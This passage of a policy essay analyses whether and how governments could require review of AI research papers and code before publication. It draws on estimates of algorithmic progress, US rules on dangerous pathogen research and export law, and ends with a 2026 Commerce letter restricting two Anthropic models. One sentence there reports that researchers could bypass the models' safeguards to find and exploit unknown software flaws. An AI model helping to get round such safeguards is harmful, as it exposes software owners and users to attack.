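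Gundlach and colleagues first took a small modern Transformer and replaced its components with older ones, one at a time. Most of the newer components had each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. All of the changes since the LSTM, tested together, gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains. A reviewer who scored papers one by one and multiplied the results would likewise overestimate their combined effect.

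Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and measured how quickly each improved with more compute. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extended to the computing budgets of 2023, their curves imply that the change from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. The "Chinchilla" rule, a 2022 DeepMind finding about how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data, reduced it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

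This is a long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. The factor of 352 is sensitive to small errors in the measured curves, and other researchers have spent far less effort tuning LSTMs than Transformers. The reconstructed total is 3,360-fold, against an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the same period, and Gundlach and colleagues are not certain what explains the difference. Their analysis stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. The general finding that a few changes matter much more at large scale is easier to believe than the exact factors.

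Google and DeepMind published both of the big changes. A laboratory that made a discovery of that size today would have strong reasons to keep it secret, and a review of papers would then miss it. Universities have less to keep secret, partly because they gain less from such discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for small training runs of 10^16 operations, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the whole period, less than hardware did.

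A university can still invent a method whose value appears only at scale, but someone with far more chips has to test it there. Scher notes that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments do badly in large ones. Blocking a typical academic paper on training methods therefore removes one candidate among many, and it would probably have failed anyway.

Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, while Gundlach and colleagues think such limits could slow it substantially. Both could be right, because researchers can often invent a method on a small cluster but need a large one to learn whether it matters and to get most of the gain from it. Limits on large clusters would also affect methods that nobody publishes.

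Some of the progress may come from better data rather than better methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one openly published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They expect careful selection of data to matter less for large models, and they stress that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, which they did not test. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may explain most of what people call algorithmic progress. A reviewer who read only papers and code would miss a better dataset, and the frontier laboratories do not release their datasets.

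### A worked example

A simple model shows how these facts affect the speed of progress. The numbers in it are illustrative. Let $g$ be the factor by which a developer's methods improve in a normal year, $p$ the share of that improvement that comes from published work, and $b$ the share of the published part that a review blocks for good. Improvements multiply, so the shares are measured in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. With a review in place,

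$$\text{yearly gain} = g^{\,1 - pb}, \qquad \text{months for a normal year's progress} = \frac{12}{1 - pb}$$

Suppose methods improve sixfold a year, published ideas supply 20 per cent of a leading laboratory's progress, and the review blocks half of those ideas. The leader loses 10 per cent of its progress, so its yearly gain falls from sixfold to about fivefold (6^0.9), and twelve months' progress takes 13.3 months. A follower that gets 70 per cent of its progress from published ideas loses 35 per cent, so its yearly gain falls to about 3.2-fold (6^0.65), and twelve months' progress takes 18.5 months.

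The difference accumulates. If the two developers had equally good methods when the review began, then after one year the follower would need 1.6 times as much compute as the leader to train an equally good model, and after three years it would need 3.8 times as much.

| Developer | Progress from published work | Part of it blocked | Yearly gain | Months for a normal year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
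| Leader | 20% | 50% | 5.0× | 13.3 |
| Leader that uses almost no outside work | 5% | 50% | 5.7× | 12.3 |
| Leader that uses a lot of outside work | 40% | 50% | 4.2× | 15.0 |
| Leader, weak review | 20% | 10% | 5.8× | 12.2 |
| Follower | 70% | 50% | 3.2× | 18.5 |
| Follower, weak review | 70% | 10% | 5.3× | 12.9 |
| Follower, near-total review | 70% | 90% | 1.9× | 32.4 |

The follower's figure of 70 per cent has some support. DeepSeek took 12 of the 17 methods catalogued in DeepSeek-V3, or 71 per cent, from other developers, although the count is a poor measure of how much each method helped. The leader's figure of 20 per cent is a guess. Scher thinks that if the frontier groups neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders could learn only what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier. A leader would seldom need to read about methods it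 had already found, which suggests a low figure.

A single country would find it difficult to block even half of the published ideas. Twelve of Barnett's 36 methods came from developers with no US connection, including six of the twelve that are newer than May 2023. A US agency that recognised and blocked every important American paper would therefore have stopped about half of the recent methods.

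The delay in months does not depend on the yearly rate of improvement, because $g$ does not appear in the second formula. Estimates of that rate differ, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes figures of around three and four times a year. At threefold, the leader's yearly gain would fall to 2.7 times and the follower's to 2.0 times, but they would still need 13.3 and 18.5 months to make what would otherwise be a year's progress.

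Two things would make the effect on the leader smaller. First, better methods supply only part of the growth in frontier capability, and most of the rest comes from more compute, which a review of papers would not affect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives 2025 figures that put the share from methods at a little over half. The share is about two fifths on the older estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, which compares the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms with a ten-million-fold growth in compute. Counting both methods and compute, a normal year's gain in capability would take the leader between 12.5 and 12.7 months. Second, acceleration of the kind METR found at Anthropic would reduce the leader's reliance on published work. If a laboratory's progress doubled because its own AI systems did more of the research, and the flow of useful outside papers stayed the same, the published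 share would fall from 20 per cent to 10. A normal year's improvement in methods would then take 12.6 months. The published share may fall less than this, because outside researchers also use AI.

The model also assumes that a blocked idea never gets out. If the review only delays ideas, or other people rediscover them, a developer loses time once and then returns to its old pace. Delaying half of the published ideas by a year would set the leader back by a total of 1.2 months and the follower by 4.2 months, however long the review continued.

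A review might also lead companies to submit fewer papers, because having to wait for an agency's decision gives them one more reason not to publish. A strict review could therefore prevent the publication of more useful papers than it blocked. That would slow followers further, and the agency would know less about the field it was supposed to monitor.

### Old ideas and slower followers

A supporter of review could object that the worked example draws the line between published and unpublished progress in the wrong place. Much of what a laboratory now keeps secret builds on published work its researchers once read. Barnett does not trace these links, but the catalogue contains some long delays between publication and use. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses warp specialization, a way of dividing work within a graphics chip that academics described in February 2014. Both DeepSeek-V3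 and Llama 3 use byte-pair encoding, a method for splitting text into pieces, which academics applied to machine translation in 2015.

Suppose half of the leader's unpublished progress builds on older published ideas. Published work then supports 60 per cent of its progress, directly or indirectly, and a review that blocked half of that work would eventually reduce the yearly gain to 3.5. Twelve months' progress would then take 17.1 months, a much larger slowdown than in the first calculation.

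But the reviewer would have to recognise these ideas years before anyone had made them useful. An official in 2014 would probably not have held back a paper on graphics chips because it might help chatbots. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms might even make small models worse and large ones better, and a reviewer would presumably dismiss these. If the agency still blocked half of the directly useful papers but only one in ten of the early ideas, the leader would need 14.0 months. The delay would also take years to appear, so it is a weak reason to want a review now if the most dangerous systems are expected within two or three years, and a better one if they are expected in fifteen.

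Slowing the followers may also be the purpose of review. Mark and Scher want to keep dangerous methods away from malicious actors and rival states, most of which are followers. On that view, the growing gap in the worked example counts in favour of review. A larger lead could give the leader time to work on safety, although a review of papers would not require it to. But review would also slow universities, start-ups and developers of open models, leaving a few companies in control of more of the technology.

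Whether slowing the developers who trail the leaders makes the world safer depends on which developers one fears. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley quoted in the article on Ioannidis's study, thinks that both published and secret research could speed up the development of models that cause serious social and safety problems. A review of papers affects only the published research. MIRI mainly fears that the most advanced developers will build superintelligence. To prevent that, an agency would need to know what happens inside the laboratories, through their chips, code or staff.

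## Deciding which papers and code must be submitted

If review is compulsory, authors need to know whether they must submit their papers to the agency. The closest working model is US oversight of research on dangerous pathogens. Officials have rewritten its rules several times since 2012.

### How US policy picks out dangerous biology

The March 2012 policy covered 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment, which HHS, the US health department, calls a well-defined subset of the life sciences. An official checking a project asked three questions.

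1. Does it involve one of the 15? The list includes Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium, smallpox virus and botulinum toxin.
2. Can one reasonably expect any of seven effects? The agent might become more harmful, defeat immunity or a vaccine, resist treatment or detection, survive or spread more easily, or infect new hosts. The work might also make a population more susceptible, or bring back an extinct agent.
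3. If both answers are yes, could someone directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security?

The first two questions take little time to answer, and the third calls for judgement. If a project met all three criteria, the funding agency weighed its risks and benefits and reviewed a plan to reduce the risks. The agency could also refuse to fund the project (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The policy would have covered the H5N1 bird-flu experiments that had caused a public dispute a few months earlier.

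The word "directly" in the third question would let nearly every capabilities paper through, since the harm from a training method is indirect.

In 2012 the funding agency made the first judgement, but today the researcher does. A companion policy in 2014 added a review by the universities and other institutions doing the work because they know it best, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014).

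| Policy | What brings a project into scope | Who must spot it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | 15 agents and seven effects | Funding agency |
| September 2014 | The same | Also the institution |
| December 2017 | Work expected to make a potential pandemic pathogen deadlier or easier to spread, with no fixed list | Funding agency, then a departmental panel |
| May 2024 | A longer list of agents, plus enhanced pandemic pathogens | Researcher and institution |
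| July 2026 | Any biological agent, if one of seven effects could have serious consequences for society | Researcher, in writing |

The 2024 policy merged and widened the earlier policies. COGR, an association of US research universities, told its members to expect to evaluate substantially more protocols. NIH, the main US funder of medical research, planned to apply the policy from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that required agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*.

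The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, more than fourteen months later. It supersedes all four earlier policies and is presented as a shift from lists to risk. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which seeks one of the seven effects or has a substantial risk of achieving it. Research that only has the potential to produce such an effect can still receive federal funding after an independent body reviews it. "Potential" means that experts would expect the effect with a "non-trivial likelihood". Baer (2026), in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, notes that distinguishing a substantial risk from a potential will often require scientific judgement.

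This is the policy in force at the end of 2026, although much of it is new or not yet in place. The review body was due by 18 October and the agencies' guidance by 17 November, though another passage of the policy allows 180 days for the guidance, or until mid-January. Until both exist, the projects that agencies flagged under the 2025 order stay paused, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). ASPR's *Research Reviews* says details of the new body will come "at a later date".

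None of these policies requires biologists to submit manuscripts to the government. They apply when biologists request funding, and the 2026 policy only suggests that journals consider stricter review of risky papers. After the H5N1 dispute, the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* listed compulsory federal prepublication review as one option for Congress, but warned that such measures might reduce the number and quality of studies.

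### What the lists caught and missed

They covered very few projects. An official told New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) that a review of research already funded had found only a handful of projects of concern. According to ASPR, the panel set up under the 2017 framework reviewed four projects in all.

Journals and private funders ran their own checks without the list of 15 agents and flagged just as little. Rappert (2014) collected the figures in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* The American Society for Microbiology's journals sent three of 16,000 manuscripts to extra security review, or about one in 5,300. The Nature group identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions as dual-use, about one in 2,600, and rejected none of them for that reason. At that rate, screening the roughly 45,000 preprints posted in arXiv's AI category in 2025 would flag about 17.

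Rappert doubts that these numbers prove dangerous biology is rare, because the US had just put billions of dollars into the kind of research most likely to raise concern, and many organisations were complaining that scientists did not recognise the dangers of their own work.

The best-known miss came before the list existed. In 2001 Australian scientists put a gene for an immune-system protein into mousepox virus. The new virus killed 60 per cent of vaccinated mice, which suggested a way to make smallpox deadlier. The list would not have helped, because mousepox is not among its 15 agents. The scientists called the result a complete surprise, while later critics argued that published work had fully predicted it. In *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification*, Godbold, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) use the case to show how much depends on what somebody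 can "reasonably anticipate". The US government's audit office found no standard for that phrase.

Their other example is a 2014 proposal to modify bat coronaviruses, which are not on the list either. The National Institutes of Health did not expect the viruses to become more transmissible or virulent in people, so it decided that the 2017 framework did not apply. Some of them proved more virulent in mice with human-like cells. Godbold and colleagues would classify genes by what they do to a host, whichever species the genes come from. Britain's three largest life-science funders already use the American list of effects without the list of agents.

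Dropping the agents brings in harmless work. About half of the 40 projects that US agencies paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Some antibody studies stopped as well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control of such research, says in the same article that the 2026 policy could be too lax or too strict.

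When officials asked for comments on the draft of the 2014 policy, one respondent suggested dropping the list of agents and using only the seven effects. OSTP kept the list because review was new to many institutions. Twelve years later, the government more or less adopted the respondent's suggestion.

### Four possible triggers for AI papers

The list of agents in the 2012 test excludes most biologists' work before they have to consider its effects. A laboratory can easily tell whether it has a listed agent such as Ebola virus. It is hard to think of an equivalent for AI. Asking whether the work involves a Transformer would exclude hardly anybody, so nearly all exclusions would have to depend on the question about effects. A legislator has roughly four kinds of trigger to choose from.

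The law could list the subjects it covers: general training methods, new model designs and ways of making either more efficient, much as the MIRI draft does. Authors could apply such a list without measuring anything, but it would go out of date. *If Anyone Builds It* observes that AlphaGo, a leading system in 2016, does not fit neatly into today's sequence of pretraining, post-training and use. A committee drafting a list in 2016 would probably have worried more about programs that play games than about programs that predict text.

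The submission rule could depend on a method's measured effect. For example, authors might have to submit any method that reaches an earlier result with half the training compute. This criterion is closest to what a government would care about, but it misses gains that come in small steps, like those from most of the newer Transformer components that Gundlach and colleagues tested. It would also give authors a reason to understate their gains, which they now have reason to exaggerate. Some would report a 1.9-fold improvement to stay below the twofold threshold.

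**The author's resources or employer.** The law could cover anyone who works for a leading developer or runs large experiments. The 2026 biology policy similarly requires an institution that takes any federal life-science money to report its privately funded risky projects as well. The agency could easily check an author's employer and resources. But the rule would miss people who work on small budgets outside the big companies, as the contestants behind Muon did, and it would cover many routine company papers.

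**A reviewer's judgement.** An expert could decide which papers look important. The expert could skim every paper, or authors could judge their own work and the agency could audit some of them, as in biology. The new US review body may check up to 25 per cent of researchers' statements that their work is not risky. At a 25 per cent audit rate, a researcher who hid three risky projects would have a 58 per cent chance of having at least one caught, if auditors recognised every concealed project they checked. Both approaches also require someone to recognise an important AI method when it first appears, and past papers give some idea of whether people can.

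### The triggers tested on five papers

For this test, the subject list covers general training methods and model designs but exempts safety research and particular applications. Work meets the effect threshold if it cuts training compute by at least half. The resources rule covers employees of large AI developers and anyone who used more than 100 high-end chips. The last column is a guess about what a competent reader would have done at the time.

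| Paper | Subject list | Halves training compute | Employer or 100 chips | Reader's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Google, 2017) | Submit, unless translation is an exempt application | Submit | Submit, because of employer | Probably let through |
| Learning from human feedback (OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017) | Exempt as safety research | Let through | Submit, because of employer | Probably let through |
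| FlashAttention (Stanford and Buffalo, 2022) | Submit | Depends on the comparison | Let through | Probably submit |
| Registers for image models (Meta and Inria, 2023) | Unclear | Let through | Submit, because of employer | Let through |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Submit | Nobody can calculate it | Submit | Submit |

The Transformer paper was about machine translation. Its smaller model beat the best earlier single model at translating English into German, with about a sixth of the estimated training compute, so a rule covering any method that halves training compute would have required its submission. This is one reason to select papers by their measured effects, because human experts were less sure about the paper. Niki Parmar, a co-author, later recalled that one conference reviewer was extremely positive, one was positive and one thought the paper was OK. The conference gave it an evening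 poster session.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" appeared on arXiv on 12 June 2017. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, and a system learned its goal from their choices. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The method saved human effort, not computing power, and it was presented as a way to give AI systems the right goals. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI then used the method to train ChatGPT. A reviewer reading about backflips and Atari games in 2017 would have been very unlikely to foresee this use and block the paper.

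FlashAttention shows how much a measured improvement depends on the metric and the baseline. It computes the same attention step as earlier methods but moves far less data in and out of the chip's main memory. In one of the paper's tests, the step took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7, even though the number of arithmetic operations rose by 13 per cent. A rule that counted operations would have rated the method slightly worse than its predecessor. Training a small GPT-2 model took 2.7 days with FlashAttention, against 9.5 with one widely used code library and 4.7 with a faster one. If review were required for methods that at least halve training time, an author could avoid it by reporting only the second comparison.

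The Meta and Inria paper is interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model. It found that image models were using patches of plain background for other calculations. Giving the models a few extra tokens, called registers, cleaned up their internal maps and raised one model's accuracy on a standard image test by about half a percentage point. Allowing the paper's publication would have been reasonable under any of the rules.

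DeepSeek-R1 was clearly important. OpenAI had shown with o1 what reasoning models could do, and DeepSeek's report described how to train one. In an early version of the model, reinforcement learning alone raised the score on a mathematics contest from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. A halving rule could not have covered the report, because OpenAI had never disclosed how much compute o1 took. DeepSeek had published the learning algorithm behind R1 nearly a year earlier, in a February 2024 paper on a small mathematics model that attracted much less attention. An American agency would have had no authority over either paper, because DeepSeek is a Chinese company.

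So a reader could have judged three of the five papers roughly correctly on the day they were published, but not the Transformer and human feedback papers, which probably mattered most. The long delays between publication and use in Barnett's catalogue also suggest that a paper's importance is hard to judge at publication. Five papers are far too few to estimate how often such judgments would be right. Four of them were included because they became famous, so the test provides almost no evidence of how many forgettable papers each rule would cover.

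The employer rule looks best in the table, with four out of five, but this is a little misleading. Google and OpenAI now publish much less, so the rule would mostly cover papers the companies had already decided were harmless to share.

Whether combining triggers helps depends on whether the law requires all of them or any one of them. The 2012 biology test requires both a listed agent and a listed effect, which keeps the number of cases small but misses any work that fails either part. A rule requiring both a listed subject and a halving would have held, at most, the Transformer paper and, if it used the slower comparison, FlashAttention. A rule requiring only one of the two would also hold R1, along with every minor variation on an optimizer. For an agency worried about missing something, the broader rule followed by a quick expert sort is probably the better design, though it relies on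 the judgement that failed for human feedback.

### Safety research that improves capabilities

Almost everyone who proposes controls wants to exempt safety research, but this is difficult because the same research can be commercially useful. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" was sincerely intended as safety research, and its method became one of the most commercially useful in the field. An exemption based on purpose would have exempted the paper from review in 2017 and would presumably have covered improved versions of the method for years afterwards.

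A paper can also contribute to capabilities indirectly, through a second paper. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a Transformer that continue a repeated pattern: if B followed A earlier in the text, they predict B when A appears again. Later that year a Stanford group built small test tasks from this finding, used them to identify what a rival to the Transformer lacked, and designed a new layer called H3 to provide it. A small model that combined H3 with attention predicted text slightly better than a comparable Transformer. The original interpretability paper reported no compute savings, and no trigger based on measured effects would have selected it for review.

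In biology, the 2012 list took purpose into account by covering work that defeats a vaccine "without clinical or agricultural justification". The 2026 list omits that phrase, although a footnote says that benefits to medicine should count in the weighing. Similar wording for AI ("improves training without a safety justification") would be nearly useless, because authors could give a safety justification for most work on making models do what people want.

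The opposite course is to exempt nothing. One critic of the MIRI draft argued online that governments are bad at separating safety from capabilities and that a ban on AI research would slow work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), partly because researchers learn a lot from experiments on capable models. Review would be milder than a ban, but safety papers would wait in the same queue as the others. A narrower exemption might cover a safety paper only if its author reports no gain in performance or efficiency. The induction-heads paper would then be exempt, while the registers paper would need review. Human feedback research would still be exempt, at least as it stood in 2017, and it is hard to write a rule that requires review of it without also requiring review of most alignment research from that period.

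### Narrower definitions

Scher and colleagues have not settled where restricted research begins either. In an online discussion after the MIRI draft appeared, one of its authors conceded that the team did not have good answers about the details of Article VIII and might spend a couple of months on them. A reader who had asked about the boundary had already offered some rules, calling them bad ideas meant to provoke better ones:

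- researchers must declare a specific task, such as protein interactions or self-driving cars, and predicting text is too broad to count
- nobody may run searches over spaces rich in possible algorithms
- a system must stop working when someone removes its knowledge of its field
- a system is forbidden if others can copy it into another field and it works well there
- a system is forbidden if official testers can make it do certain dangerous things
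- researchers must explain why the work is promising, in terms specific to their field

Several of these fail on the papers above. The Transformer had a specific task, translation. Any competent author can produce field-specific reasons. The ban on searches would need a definition at least as difficult as the one it replaces. Testing by officials would be slow and would require a finished system.

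The copying rule identifies general methods surprisingly well. A later version of the Transformer paper applied the same design to parsing English sentences. Human feedback worked on both games and simulated robots, and FlashAttention speeds up almost anything that uses attention. All three would count as general methods, based on evidence their authors already had or could have produced in a week. The registers paper dealt only with images, so its status would depend on whether somebody tried the idea elsewhere. However, the rule is too broad, because it would also cover much of statistics and any good general-purpose software. It might work better as a question on a submission form than as grounds for a ban.

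The same reader worried as much about the committee as about the definition. Officials would face constant pressure to allow more and could easily convince themselves that they had drawn a good boundary when they had not.

### Code

Code needs its own rule because, unlike a paper, it has no single moment of publication. Programmers save their work in "commits", batches of changes that may be only a few lines long, and a busy public repository receives dozens a day. Anyone can read a commit as soon as it is uploaded. If an agency objects a week later, other people already have copies, and the old version stays in the repository's history unless someone rewrites that history.

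Biology is of little help in deciding which AI papers and code must be submitted. The U.S. Government's 2026 policy on biological research mostly exempts purely computational work, including software for designing new organisms, unless a country or organisation of concern takes part.

Two of the triggers work poorly for code. A subject list would cover nearly every commit to the main machine-learning libraries. An employer rule would be hard to apply to contributors who use pseudonyms or work in their spare time. A trigger based on measured effects is more promising, because a machine can time the code before and after a change, which it cannot do with a paper.

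In the contest that produced Muon, the record time fell by a factor of about 37. If the gain had come in 40 equal steps, each would have cut the time by about 9 per cent, and a rule requiring review only when a single commit halved the time would never have applied. A rule that compared each version with the last reviewed one would have required five reviews. That seems manageable, and this second rule would put the duty on whoever maintains the repository instead of on each contributor.

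It works only where there is an agreed benchmark. Most repositories don't have one, so their maintainers would have to judge for themselves what to submit, or submit every numbered release. Reviewing releases would be simpler to run, but the code in a release has usually been public for weeks by the time it gets a number. To hold anything back, maintainers would have to stop working in the open. Frontier laboratories would not have to change how they work, because their training code is already private.

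## Finding the legal power to require review

No US statute requires researchers to show the government an ordinary paper on AI methods before publishing it. To require this, an agency would have to adapt a law that Congress wrote for weapons, patents or trade, or ask Congress for a new one. Export law is the natural place to start, because it covers information as well as goods, and the Commerce Department has already applied it to AI models.

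### Export rules and the exclusion for published work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover products, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The State Department administers the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons on the US Munitions List and related technical data. With very few exceptions, exporting anything on that list requires a licence, according to Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies*. Both sets of rules bind anybody who holds a controlled item, including professors and hobbyists.

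Sharing technology or source code with a foreign national can count as an export even if nothing leaves the building. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes this rule on deemed exports. If the university researcher's cost-halving method were controlled, explaining it on a whiteboard to a doctoral student from China would legally count as an export to China.

Her paper would still not need an export licence. General training methods do not seem to be on the Commerce Control List, which sets out the items that need licences, and unlisted technology can go to most destinations without one. Even if her method were listed, the controls would normally stop applying once she intended to publish it.

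eCFR's *Published*, the August 2026 text of section 734.7, excludes unclassified technology and software that is available to the public without restriction. A library copy counts, and so does a talk at an open conference or a post on a public website. A manuscript counts as soon as the author sends it to co-authors, editors or conference organisers, provided that the author intends it to become public if they accept it.

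Section 734.8, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, goes further by excluding from the regulations the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. The exclusion covers research in science, engineering or mathematics, provided the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs* add that the exclusion applies whether or not a journal accepts the paper.

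The present export rules are nearly useless for reviewing papers. An author who submits a manuscript for review plainly intends to publish it, and that intention takes the work outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company that keeps a training method proprietary brings it under the EAR, but can take it out again by publishing it. The rules were meant to stop secrets from leaking abroad, so they exempt most of the work that a prepublication review agency would want to examine.

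A compulsory review would also interfere with the exclusion. Section 734.8 allows a short delay to protect patents, a sponsor's check for its own proprietary information, and federal laboratories' internal review of their own staff's work, but otherwise researchers must be free to publish. Berkeley Lab tells its scientists that they lose the exclusion if a sponsor or the government has to approve publication. They regain it when the restriction ends, and research that people voluntarily submit to government review qualifies once they release it in line with the outcome. So while the agency reviewed the researcher's manuscript, her method would probably be subject to the EAR. That would rarely matter for an unlisted method, but if BIS also put training methods on its list, she might need a licence to discuss her own unpublished work with her Chinese student.

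BIS could change the exclusion without new legislation, and it has already made two exceptions to section 734.7. Some published encryption software remains controlled, as do files that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a firearm. The encryption exception is mild in practice, since people who post source code that uses non-standard cryptography mainly have to email BIS and the NSA its location. Adding a third exception for AI training code or papers, along with a new entry on the control list, is probably the shortest route to compulsory review in the United States. But an exception for papers would go further than the existing two, which cover files that a machine can run. Even the old controls on encryption code drew a constitutional challenge from the mathematician Daniel Bernstein.

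The ITAR's exemption for fundamental research is narrower. It covers only accredited American institutions of higher education, so a company or an independent researcher has to rely on other grounds. In 2015 the State Department proposed text stating explicitly that people need permission before making technical data public, but it never adopted that text. The larger obstacle to requiring review under the ITAR is that the Munitions List covers military items, which might include a method for steering a missile but would not include a better optimizer for language models.

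### The Corson report and NSDD-189

The exclusion grew out of a Cold War argument over whether Soviet engineers were learning too much from American universities. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, concluded that a great deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. It recommended leaving most university research free of controls. Restrictions short of classification could be justified in a narrow grey area, if all of these conditions held:

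- the technology was developing rapidly and could move quickly from basic science to application
- it had direct military uses, or was dual-use and involved production techniques
- the Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit in the near term
- the United States was the only source, or any other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls

If China replaces the Soviet Union in the panel's conditions, AI capabilities research easily meets the one about speed, and a supporter of review could argue that it meets the two about military use. It fails the last condition because Chinese laboratories publish important methods themselves. The panel's suggestion for the grey area is still interesting as a design. A term in the research contract would require authors to send a manuscript to the publisher and the funding agency at the same time. The agency would have 60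 days to ask for changes but could not order them.

President Reagan made the panel's main conclusion official policy in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research and industrial development. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded work at universities and laboratories, the agency has to classify it, and should consider doing so before awarding the grant. Officials who dislike the findings of an unclassified project are not supposed to pressure the researchers afterwards.

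The directive allows restrictions under existing statutes, including export law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that a careful reading of the directive's text and cover memorandum revealed a loophole.

NSDD-189 apparently still stands. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed in *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189* (2001) that it "shall remain in effect" while the Bush administration reviewed its export policies. Berkeley Lab's export guidance still refers to it, and no president is known to have revoked it. But it protects universities less than many academics seem to assume. It binds only the executive branch, covers only federally funded research, and could be withdrawn with a president's signature. The exclusion in the EAR would remain in force if that happened, because it is a separate regulation.

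### Export controls on AI models

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a control on model weights. According to its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the control applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and companies would have needed authorisation to send the weights to a broad set of countries. It exempted models with openly available weights and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. A developer could therefore escape the control by publishing the weights, much as an author escapes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) by publishing a paper.

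The control never had much practical effect. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect, though some commentators had treated it as dead since the announcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally ended the control on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the entry for model weights among the provisions removed.

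By then the same administration had used export law far more aggressively. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A US company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice,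 so it switched the models off for everyone.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

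The letter rested on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and section 744.22 of the EAR allows licence requirements where an item might reach foreign military intelligence. Lawyers found both a poor fit. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. BIS had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown points out that a bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

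Commerce's best reply may be distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to an enormous number of questions. If distillation can copy a model's abilities, access to the model begins to look like a transfer of technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay questions this argument because the EAR do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though people can, with difficulty, work back from the program to its source code.

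Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls altogether, after Anthropic agreed to terms that included proactively finding and addressing security problems, DW reported.

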